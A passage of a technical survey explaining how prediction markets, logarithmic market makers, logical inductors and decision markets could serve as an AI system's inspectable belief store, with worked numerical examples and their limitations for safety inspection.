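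Even without a deliberate conflict, the model may fail to use what it reads. In Singh's test of Nous, 841 questions each needed a single stored fact. On about a third of them, the language model answered wrongly or declined to answer, although the relevant information was in its prompt. If the confidences come from asking a language model, they have the same faults as the model's other answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated beliefs can conflict with their actions and break the laws of probability.

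## Markets whose prices are the system's credences

A belief store can also get its credences from betting. In an internal market, programs called *traders* buy and sell claims. Each claim pays 1 unit of play money if a particular statement proves true and nothing if it proves false. A trader with a credence of 0.7 in the statement expects to profit by buying the claim at any price below 0.7 or selling it at any price above. The system uses the market price as its credence in the statement. Designers don't have to know in advance which trader is best informed, because traders that bet badly lose money and therefore have less influence on the price.

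People already use such markets to make forecasts. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a comparison in which an American election market was closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 cases.

### A program that always quotes a price

In an ordinary market, every trade needs a willing buyer and a willing seller. If one trader has information about a statement and all the others know that they have none, nobody will bet against the informed trader, so the price never comes to reflect the information. Hanson's solution is a *market maker*, a program that will buy or sell any claim at its current price. His best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) analyses it in detail.

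Let q<sub>i</sub> be the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i. The market maker keeps a running total C and sets the price p<sub>i</sub> of each outcome as follows:

$$C(q)=b\,\ln\sum_j e^{q_j/b},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

A trader who buys shares pays the resulting increase in C. Suppose there are two outcomes, "the bridge will hold" and "the bridge will not hold", b is 100, and nobody has traded yet. Both prices are 0.50. A trader then buys 50 shares in "hold":

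$$100\ln(e^{0.5}+1)-100\ln 2\approx 28.1,\qquad p_{\text{hold}}=\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1}\approx 0.62$$

The shares cost about 0.56 each on average because the price rises during the purchase. If the bridge holds, the trader receives 50 and makes a profit of 21.9. Otherwise, the trader loses the 28.1 it paid. A trader that cares only about this bet maximizes its expected profit by moving the price exactly to its own credence, so a trader with a credence of 0.62 would stop buying here.

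The two prices are always positive and sum to 1. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that such prices rule out sure-win bets like the one against the lorry planner's contradictory credences.

The market maker usually loses money, and this loss is what the designers pay for the traders' information. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the loss depends only on where the price starts and ends. With N outcomes and equal starting prices, the loss is at most b ln N, which is 69.3 in the example. The designers choose b, which also determines how easily the price moves. If b were 10, the same 50 shares would push the price to 0.99.

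### How settled bets teach the market

The learning is easiest to follow when there is no market maker and traders bet against each other at the price that balances their bets. Suppose each trader follows the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. If a trader's credence p in a statement is above the price m, it stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on the statement being true. If p is below m, it stakes a fraction (m − p)/m on the statement being false.

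Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that the price is then the average of the traders' credences, weighted by wealth. With a wealth of 60 behind a credence of 0.8 and a wealth of 40 behind 0.3, the price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. At that price, both traders stake half their wealth:

| | Credence | Wealth before | Stake | Wealth if true | Wealth if false |
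|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader A | 0.8 | 60 | 30 on true | 80 | 30 |
| Trader B | 0.3 | 40 | 20 on false | 20 | 70 |

If the statement proves true and the traders keep the same credences for the next similar claim, that claim's price will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the statement proves false instead, the next claim's price will be 0.45.

These transfers of wealth follow Bayes' rule. If A's share of the wealth is the prior probability that A has the right model, then the posterior after a true outcome is 0.6 × 0.8/0.60 = 0.8, which is A's new share. The market therefore does a version of the averaging over programs described earlier, with each program's wealth as the credence in it, and a reader can inspect this wealth as well as the price.

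Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders betting repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each trader had a random credence that never changed, but the market price still closely followed the event's observed frequency. After 10 successes in 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated among traders with credences near 2/3, and its distribution almost exactly matched the Bayesian posterior.

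They also prove a limit on how far the market can fall behind its best trader. Suppose a forecaster gets a penalty of ln(1/p) for giving probability p to what happens. Over any series of claims, the market's total penalty exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For 100 traders who start with equal wealth, this is about 4.6, whether they bet on 50 claims or 50,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But it only compares the market with its own traders, so if they all overlook a hazard, the price won't reflect it.

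The result also depends on how the traders bet. In another simulation, traders staked only a fifth of what the Kelly rule recommends, and the price kept swinging with recent outcomes long after the observed frequency had settled.

### Markets of learned models

The traders can themselves be machine-learning models. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) gives each trader a probability distribution and a utility function that determines how much risk it takes. Traders with logarithmic utility, who bet by the Kelly rule, produce prices equal to the wealth-weighted average of their credences. Traders with exponential utility ignore their wealth and produce prices equal to the geometric mean of their credences, rescaled to sum to 1. With exponential utility, traders A and B would set a price of about 0.57 instead of 0.60. An inspector has to know the betting rule to interpret a price, but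 the designers of an internal market can write that rule.

Storkey also considers traders that specialise in a few variables and accept the market's prices for everything else. With exponential utility, prices are a product of small factors, one for each specialist, much as a Bayesian network is a product of small tables. He left how such a market should learn to later work. One follow-up, *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (2012), updated the traders' wealth based on their results, and its markets of classifiers beat the standard classifiers on every dataset tested.

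A market maker itself also learns from trades. Chen and Vaughan compare it with algorithms that combine advice from several experts. A standard one, Weighted Majority, gives an expert with total loss L a weight proportional to e<sup>−ηL</sup>, where η sets the speed of learning. The logarithmic market maker's prices follow the same formula if each expert's losses are treated as sales of shares in that expert. For trades of a given size, a larger b means slower learning.

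The limit on the market maker's loss then becomes a limit on the algorithm's errors. If each loss is between 0 and 1, the algorithm's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most 2√(T ln N), which is about 0.03 per round with 10 experts and 10,000 rounds. Chen and Vaughan offer this as part of the reason prediction markets tend to be accurate. However, the bound concerns the losses fed to the algorithm, which in a market are trades, so if the traders share a false belief, the market maker's prices will come to reflect it.

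### Prices for compound statements

People who query a belief store will want credences in combinations of statements, such as "there will be fog and the ferry will sail". A *combinatorial market* has one market maker for every combination of a set of basic events. Suppose its prices are:

| | Ferry cancelled | Ferry sails |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No fog | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The price of a compound claim is the sum of the prices of the cases in which it is true, so "there will be fog or the ferry will be cancelled" costs 0.46. The credence in a cancellation given fog is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

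A trader can also bet on a cancellation given fog, which leaves its wealth unchanged if there is no fog. If the bet raises the conditional credence to 0.75, the top row becomes 0.30 and 0.10. The credence in fog stays at 0.40, while the credence in a cancellation rises from 0.26 to 0.36. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the credence in the condition unchanged. A trader that specialises in ferries can therefore correct the market's credences about cancellations without changing its credence in fog.

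Covering all the combinations doesn't increase the designers' maximum loss. For 50 yes-or-no events with b at 100, the maximum loss is about 3,466 whether the designers run 50 separate markets or one combined market. But the combined market has more than a quadrillion possible outcomes, and its prices depend on sums over all of them.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, prove that computing exact prices is *#P-hard*, even if traders can bet only on statements of the form "A or B". This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so no fast method is likely to give exact prices in every case.

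The proof turns a switch puzzle like the earlier one into a series of trades. Suppose there are three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". For each rule, a trader buys enough shares in that statement to multiply the weight of every setting that obeys it by 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. The five settings that obey both rules then weigh 64 each, the two that obey only one weigh 8 each, and the one that obeys neither weighs 1, for a total of 337. Dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 5, the number of solutions. The total can be computed from the market's prices, so a fast way to compute prices would also give a fast way to count solutions. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of market makers.

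Designers can limit which combinations the market represents. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues describe markets that use a Bayesian network in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2016). One of them, DAGGRE, ran from 2011 to 2013 with about 100 claims at a time on foreign events, and they planned its successor for about 1,000. Hanson has also suggested running several market makers on overlapping sets of events and letting traders profit from disagreements between them. Until a trader notices a disagreement, though, the store contains two credences for the same statement. If prices are approximate, traders can also profit from errors in the arithmetic and gain influence without any knowledge of the world.

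### Readable prices with unreadable reasons

A market can log every trade, so an inspector can see which traders moved a price and how they became rich, but the reasons for the trades may be much harder to find. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) describes a market that predicts whether other researchers could reproduce a published finding. Its traders are bots that bet according to features extracted from the paper that reported the finding. Its developers trained the bots on the outcomes of 400 replication studies and on expert evaluations, using an algorithm modelled on natural selection. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) explains that this algorithm keeps the bots that make a profit and removes the others, and it likens the bots to neurons in a neural network.

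Anyone can read a closing price of 0.3 for "this finding will replicate", but the reasons behind the price can be harder to read. In the market described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), each bot's decision to buy depends on whether the paper being assessed falls inside a certain region of a space of features. A reader could look up the region for every bot that traded and still have no explanation of the price in human terms. Designers could admit only traders with short, readable programs, but would then lose whatever information the opaque traders contributed.

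The price may also omit things that the traders know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three language models private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, and let them trade through a logarithmic market maker. Across 1,772 markets, the median final price of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest of four kinds of puzzle, 0.73 in the third, and 0.5 in the hardest. To solve the hardest puzzles, the models had to reason through several levels of what the others knew about one another's clues. Newer models did better on the other three kinds, but on the hardest they produced prices near 0.5 instead of confidently wrong ones.

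A price of 0.5 in these markets accurately reflected the trading, even though the three traders' combined information was enough to give the answer. Letting them post public messages did not make the prices more accurate. In 99% of markets, the messages were on average shorter than the models' private notes and differed from them in content. An inspector might have learned more from the notes than from the price.

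Settlement is another weak point. Hanson assumes that people can eventually check what happened with little controversy. But a claim such as "the diamond is still in the vault" may have no better judge than a person watching a camera. If the camera can be fooled, the most profitable traders will be evaluation simulators, and the price will be a credence about the judge's verdict. (Markets in mathematical sentences can use proofs as their judge, though a proof may take a long time to arrive.)

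### Prices that few traders have examined

A market maker quotes a price for every claim, even claims nobody has bet on. A new two-outcome market starts at 0.50, which looks the same as a 0.50 that has survived thousands of trades by well-informed traders. An inspector therefore needs to see both the price and how much traders have staked.

Traders may ignore a claim because it pays too little. Even a trader that learns the answer for certain makes at most b ln 2 by moving the price from 0.50 to 0 or 1, where b is the market's subsidy parameter. If b is 1, that is about 0.7, so a trader that would have to spend 5 units on computing time to find the answer will leave the price alone. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forum post, argues that b should reflect how important a question is. For a safety guarantee, the designers would have to list the claims about serious harm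 in advance and subsidize them the most.

Lightly traded markets can still have accurate prices. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the outcomes of 679 markets on Polymarket, a betting site, with their prices seven days before the end. Of the 508 markets that attracted less attention, 363 had accurate prices, with an average error of 0.033. The other 145 had an average error of 0.545, worse than quoting 0.50 every time. By subtraction, about 89% of the high-attention markets had accurate prices, against 71% of the rest. All 679 markets were among the site's 1,000 largest, so the comparison is weak evidence about claims that hardly anyone trades.

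Traders are especially likely to leave compound claims unexamined because, as Chen, Fortnow and colleagues note, combinations divide their attention among an exponential number of outcomes. Suppose a market covers the failure of two cooling pumps, and traders have moved the price of each failure to 0.10. If nobody has bet on how the failures are related, the market maker treats them as independent, and the store returns 0.01 for both pumps failing together even though no trader has considered that question. The pumps might share a power supply, which could make the real probability 0.08.

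## Logical induction and prices on arbitrary sentences

The markets described so far cover claims that their designers chose in advance, but many questions about software won't be among them. An engineer might ask what a pump controller's code returns on input 5,000, or whether it will ever open two particular valves at the same time. The code determines the answers, but computing them could take too long to be practical.

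Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such questions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of φ, "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, as it implies every theorem of arithmetic. A coherent reasoner's credence in a statement must be at least as high as its credence in anything that implies it, so its credence in φ must be 1. If φ is false, its credence must be 0. A coherent reasoner must therefore already know every theorem.

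The betting argument for coherence requires the same thing, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that a reasoner hasn't worked out can guarantee a profit against that reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker's computing time. A system that meets their weaker standard is called a *logical inductor*.

### Traders, proofs and plausible worlds

A logical inductor is a market that runs in discrete steps called days. Each day, a *deductive process* supplies it with a finite set of proved sentences, which grows over time. On day n, for example, the set might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The system's *belief state* is a finite list of sentences with a price for each, and every sentence not on the list has a price of 0. As in the earlier markets, a share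 is worth 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if not.

On each day n, a trader prepares a strategy for buying and selling at that day's prices. The trader is *efficiently computable* if its preparation time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For instance, a trader limited to n<sup>2</sup> steps has 100 steps on day 10 and 10,000 on day 100.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so shares in them never pay out. The theory therefore defines the value of a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to each sentence that fits the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. It may still contain a contradiction that nobody has found.

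Suppose A costs 0.6 and "A and B" costs 0.7. A trader can buy a share in the first and sell a share in the second:

| World | Gain from buying A | Gain from selling "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| A true, B false | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| A false | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The trader gains at least 0.1 whether or not A and B are true. If the market offered these prices every day, the trader's profit would grow without limit, with no risk of loss.

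Other profits depend on proofs. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, the proof arrives on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. On day 9 the trader could still be down 4.5 in some plausible world. By day 1,000 it has paid 500 for shares that are worth 1,000 in every plausible world.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. If T<sub>i</sub> stands for everything it buys and sells on day i, including the cash, this means

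$$\inf_{n,W}\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)>-\infty\quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{n,W}\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)=\infty$$

where W(…) is the value of these trades in world W, and W ranges over the worlds that are plausible on day n. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process. Each day, it admits one more trader from a list of all efficiently computable traders and sets prices at which the admitted traders, as a group, can gain almost nothing.

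The algorithm first limits what each trader can lose. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) gives a compact version that cancels an order if the trader could not cover it in at least one plausible world. The algorithm can check this because the answer depends only on the finitely many sentences the trader has traded.

It then combines the traders' orders into those of a single trader. The first trader might get a budget of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, so that together they can never lose more than 1. If any one of them could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited and the others' limited losses can't cancel it.

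Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader has no profitable trade. This is simple with one sentence. Suppose the combined trader would buy 3 − 5p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. It buys below 0.6, sells above 0.6, and does neither at 0.6, so the algorithm sets the price at 0.6. If the trader would still buy at a price of 1, the algorithm could set the price at 1, since a share is never worth more than that.

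With many sentences, the order for each one can depend on all the prices. Let f<sub>i</sub>(p) be the number of shares in sentence i that the combined trader wants when the list of prices is p, and consider this rule for adjusting each price:

$$p_i\ \longmapsto\ \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ p_i+f_i(p))\big)$$

The rule raises the price of each sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of each sentence it would sell. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader makes no trades, except perhaps buying at 1 or selling at 0, neither of which can make a profit.

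On day n, the algorithm searches through fractions until it gets close enough to such a list of prices that the combined trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. Its gains over all days add up to at most 1, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders it combines.

Continuity also deals with a paradox. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 0.5". A share of χ is worth 1 if today's price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at every other price would leave the algorithm with no stable price. Continuity rules out such sudden switches, so a trader that buys at lower prices and sells at higher ones must do neither at some price in between.

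### Patterns ahead of proof

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their theorems from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked the property. They prove, for instance, that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 0.2 each time.

The limiting prices are coherent. They give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. This alone is a modest achievement, since a program could give every sentence a price of 0 and change it to 1 once it found a proof. The more useful theorems concern credences before a proof is found.

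Suppose a controller's code returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove this in general, and each input takes far longer to run than the last. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the code returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Each φ<sub>n</sub> is quick to write down, and running the code would eventually prove it. Under these conditions the theorem on *provability induction* states that

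$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\phi_n)=1$$

where P<sub>n</sub> is the price on day n. From some day on, the system has a credence close to 1 in φ<sub>n</sub> by day n, even if the proof would take until day 2<sup>n</sup>. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The prices also become consistent with relationships between sentences. The system may not know whether the code returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but by day n its three credences will sum to about 1. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" will be about 0.1 until the system can calculate the digit.

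Calibration here means that, among the sentences in a series that the system prices at about 0.8 when their turn comes, the proportion of true ones settles at about 80% in the long run, if it settles at all. This assumes that each sentence has a proof or a refutation. The proportion may never settle, even when the prices are right. For example, a series might have blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences, with each block entirely true or entirely false depending on a distant digit of π. A price of 0.5 is right for every sentence, but if only the block of 1,000 is true, 90% of the sentences so far are true at the end of that block and 9% at the end of the next.

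Logical inductors also develop accurate credences about their own current credences, for example about the sentence "today's price of φ is between 0.6 and 0.7". This property adds little to access by itself, because an inspector can read the price of φ directly. But it means that the system's self-descriptions eventually match its prices, and training can't guarantee such a match for a reporter attached to a network.

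### Which sentences have a price today

On any given day, a logical inductor's belief state lists prices for only finitely many sentences, although its language contains infinitely many and each has a limiting price. A query about any unlisted sentence returns 0, and so does a query about its negation. An inspector who asked about "the controller will open both valves on input 5,000" might take the 0 as reassurance when no trader had yet considered the question. Ordinary market makers also quote default prices, but a default of 0.5 is less likely to be mistaken for certainty. A safe interface would have to report whether the sentence was listed.

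For any sentence, there is a day after which the list always includes it or its negation, because their prices approach a sum of 1. But the criterion gives an inspector no way to make that day come sooner. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't choose which sentences to work on, so it can't concentrate its computing time on those that matter for a decision.

Even a listed sentence can have a bad price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because errors on finitely many days can't give a trader unlimited profits. A guardrail that used that day's prices would calculate zero risk for every action. Proof that a system satisfies the criterion is therefore no evidence that the price an inspector reads today is accurate.

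Conditional queries have the same problem. As before, the credence in A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on day 17, "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, because the system hasn't yet learned how the sentences are related. The ratio is 12, which their definition caps at 1. They also prove that, over time, prices conditional on B behave like those of a logical inductor that has B as an extra axiom. This guarantee has little value if the system can refute B, since the price of B then approaches 0.

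People must also translate their questions into the formal language. A deductive process could supply theorems and also observations, such as the colour of each pixel in a camera's picture, and the system would learn to predict later pictures. But the theory doesn't explain how to define "somebody is hurt" in terms of pixels.

### How long an inspector would have to wait

The theorems guarantee that each pattern will hold from some day on, but they don't specify the day. A participant in the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* explains why no general method could calculate when a price will be close to its limit. Suppose a program could calculate how long to run the market for any sentence's price to come within 0.1 of its limit. The sentences priced above 0.5 at that point would include every provable sentence and no refutable ones. Logicians have shown that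 no program can separate provable from refutable sentences in this way for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

The essay's writer makes the related complaint that the criterion depends only on whether a trader's profits are unlimited, not on how quickly the market corrects the prices that produce them. He argues that if the algorithm were changed to stop admitting traders after some enormous number, it would lose all the paper's guarantees, but he would see no difference in the output during his lifetime. He compares the criterion to a method for solving equations that tries every fraction in an arbitrary order and eventually gets as close to the answer as anyone likes.

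Another participant replies that any learner takes longer to find more complicated patterns, and that ordinary Bayesian learning depends on its prior in the same way. He also points out that an algorithm that stopped after a certain number of traders would keep the guarantees that depend on those traders.

The construction supports this reply with a limit on each trader's gain that holds every day. Suppose the budgets are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The combined trader gains at most 1, and the other traders together lose less than 1, so the trader in place k can contribute less than 2. Because its orders count at only 2<sup>−k</sup> of their full size, its full-size gain must stay below 2<sup>k+1</sup>, which is 4 for the first trader. If that trader bought 100 shares of A and sold 100 of "A and B" whenever "A and B" was priced at least 0.1 above A, it would gain at least 10 the first time this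 happened, so the algorithm can't set such prices even once.

Designers could enforce coherence among a few important sentences from the start by placing the relevant traders near the top of the list. But each trader placed there pushes the others down, and the limit on a trader's gains doubles with each place. The trader in place 100 can't start until day 100, and it may gain up to about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> before the limit stops it. A trader that reinvests its profits reaches its limit much sooner than one that always stakes the same amount, but some traders have to wait for proofs before they can reinvest.

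Each day's computation is also far too slow for practical use. Checking what a trader could lose on 50 sentences can require considering as many combinations as the combined market for 50 events. Searching for prices for those sentences in steps of 0.01 would mean choosing among about 10<sup>100</sup> lists of prices, and the required precision increases every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that admitting only faster traders, such as those that take at most n<sup>2</sup> steps, would make the market faster, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

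Even if a system could quote the limiting prices every day, a trader could exploit that market. For example, the market might price sequences of coin tosses whose results the deductive process never reveals. There are 2<sup>m</sup> possible sequences of m tosses and their limiting prices sum to 1, so at least one sequence costs no more than 2<sup>−m</sup>. Each day the trader sells yesterday's shares for what it paid and spends 1 on the next sequence, so it never risks more than 1. When it reaches the cheapest sequence of 20 tosses, it holds at least a million shares, and in some plausible world each of them is worth 1. Its possible gain grows without limit as the sequences get longer.

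This doesn't make the limiting prices incoherent or wrong, because the trader makes its fortune only in worlds that no proof will ever confirm. But it does mean that being hard to exploit is different from having good credences. One possible fix is to ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with zero probability.

### Statements that no proof will settle

Any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some sentences with neither a proof nor a refutation. In an internal market that paid out only on proofs, shares in these sentences would be worthless, and prices would measure provability instead of truth. Logical inductors avoid this by valuing shares in every plausible world. If the deductive process proves "A or B", then one share of A and one share of B must together be worth at least 1, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence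 is true. A trader who bought ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3 would have paid 5 for holdings worth at least 10.

The limiting price of an undecidable sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for a total of 1. Because the sentence is never refuted, all the shares would have value in some plausible world.

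The result is reasonable for a sentence that the axioms leave open, but awkward for safety. Suppose the controller never opens both valves, but the axioms can't prove it. The credence on day n in "the code doesn't open both valves on input n" approaches 1 as n grows. The credence in "the code never opens both valves" stays below 1 forever, because some plausible worlds contain nonstandard numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, on which the code fails. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no system with computable prices and a coherent limit can approach certainty in every general statement whose instances are all true.

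Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction doesn't account for how a general statement is related to its instances, and that it depends on a particular set of axioms but gives no reason to trust them. Their alternative pays traders according to the outcome of a game.

Ordinary bets can handle claims that are verifiable or falsifiable. "Bob will die" is *verifiable*: if it is true, people will eventually find out, and a ticket can pay then. "Bob is immortal" is *falsifiable*, so a ticket can pay 1 immediately on condition that the holder returns the money if Bob dies. Neither method works for "some valve setting will never cause a leak" if there are infinitely many settings. No record can prove this claim, because a setting that hasn't caused a leak so far might cause one tomorrow, and no record can refute it, because an untried setting might work.

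Testing a claim about all numbers on ever larger finite samples can give the wrong answer every time. "There is a largest number" is true of the numbers up to 10, and of those up to 1,000, but false of all numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable procedure can give every sentence of first-order logic (the standard formal language of "there is" and "for every") a value that converges over time to 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

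In their market, a share in the valve claim is the right to play the Verifier against a Falsifier, and its price is what traders will pay for that right. The Verifier might choose setting 12. The Falsifier then chooses a day, such as day 900, and the Verifier wins 1 if setting 12 causes no leak on that day. Players may also name several numbers at once. Every game ends in a question that observation or calculation can answer.

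Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader can exploit this market and that its prices converge. The price of a claim approaches 1 if some program can play the Verifier and beat every program that plays the Falsifier. But a claim can be true even if no such program exists. For instance, every pump might have a safe setting even though no single program can find one for every pump from its description. The theorem doesn't determine the price of a claim when neither side has a winning program. Traders' expectations about winning would set that price, so an inspector who read 0.3 couldn't conclude that the claim was probably false.

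Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their result is weak for these claims. They expect the limiting prices to break an ordinary law of probability. The price of "some setting is safe" need not equal the limit of the prices of "one of the first 10 settings is safe", "one of the first 100 settings is safe", and so on.

They also suggest that people could run a practical version as an ordinary auction with buyers and sellers. But if one side took much more computing time to play than the other, traders would pay less for that side, and the price would combine the probability of winning with the cost of playing. They propose a separate market in game-playing programs, so that traders could add this cost back when estimating the probability.

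## Agents that act on market prices

When an agent uses market prices to choose its actions, the prices affect which bets are settled, unlike in a market that only makes forecasts. Traders can then gain by influencing the agent's choices. Robin Hanson proposed this kind of market, called a *decision market*, for human organisations. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. Traders bet on the outcome of each possible action, and the decision maker takes the action with the best prices. The market then cancels all bets on the other actions and returns the stakes.

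### A low price that nothing corrects

Suppose an agent clears blocked pipes with either water or steam. Water works half the time and steam works 9 times in 10, but the agent has never tried steam. Two traders bet by the Kelly rule, so each price is their wealth-weighted average credence. Both have a credence of 0.5 that water will work. Trader A, with a wealth of 95, has a credence of 0.05 that steam will work, and trader B, with a wealth of 5, has a credence of 0.9. The price of success with steam is

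$$0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.9\approx 0.09$$

The agent uses water because the price of success is 0.50 with water and 0.09 with steam. The traders agree about water, so no money changes hands, and the market refunds their bets on steam. A therefore still has 95 when the next pipe blocks, and the price of success with steam is still 0.09 after a thousand pipes. If the agent had tried steam once and it had worked, B's wealth would have risen to about 49 and the price to 0.46. A second success would have raised the price to 0.85.

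A logical inductor can have the same fault, because its criterion rules out only unlimited trading profits, and refunded bets make no profit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that an agent can't simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities.

An inspector would have trouble noticing the error. The price of 0.09 is readable, it agrees with the other prices, and it is the reason the agent avoids steam. The market's record of settled bets also looks good, because all those bets concern water.

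### Traders who mislead the decision maker

Traders can also make a price wrong on purpose. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager wants to hire the developer who is more likely to finish a project on time. The price is 0.60 for one candidate, here called Ann, and 0.80 for the other, Ben. A trader believes Ben's price is right but Ann's should be 0.70. The trader would earn nothing by correcting Ann's price, because the manager would hire Ben and the market would refund the bets on Ann.

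The trader does better by also selling claims on Ben until their price falls below 0.70. The manager then hires Ann, and the market refunds the misleading trades on Ben. With the logarithmic market maker and b at 100, the trader expects to make about 2.2 from the bets on Ann.

A single predictor can have a similar incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports honestly, the decision maker takes the better action and the average score is −0.69. If it reports 0.2 for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

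### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues remove this motive by having the decision maker take every action with some positive probability and divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. If d<sub>a</sub> is the probability of action a, and s<sub>a</sub> is the trader's expected payment in an ordinary market about that action, the total expected payment is

$$\sum_a d_a\times\frac{s_a}{d_a}=\sum_a s_a$$

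The probabilities cancel, so the trader gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the manager will hire Ann with probability 0.05. Correcting her price then earns the trader about 43 if the manager hires her, or 2.2 on average. Pushing Ben's price down to 0.65 would lose the trader 5.4 on average, however it affected the decision.

The remedy fails if any action has a probability of zero. Two traders who disagree only about that action have the same expected payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best policy for both. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that a market with strict incentives for honesty must give every action a nonzero probability.

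The agent therefore sometimes has to take actions it expects to be worse. Taking them less often increases the possible payments. If a market starts at 0.50 with b at 100, the designers can lose up to 69.3 on an action the agent always takes, but up to 69,300 on one it takes one time in a thousand. With a budget of 1,000, they might have to give each action a probability of at least 7%. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make traders' rewards vary widely.

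Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised to sometimes hire the slower developer. Credibility is less of a problem inside an AI system, where designers can write the random choice into the code. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact decision rule as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

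But this requirement creates a problem for safety. Designers may want to forbid an agent from ever opening two valves at once. The market would then never settle claims about what would happen if both valves were open, so traders would have no incentive to price those claims honestly, even though an inspector may care about them most. If designers allow the action, the agent will occasionally open both valves. They could settle the claims in a simulator, but the prices would then be forecasts of the simulator's results.

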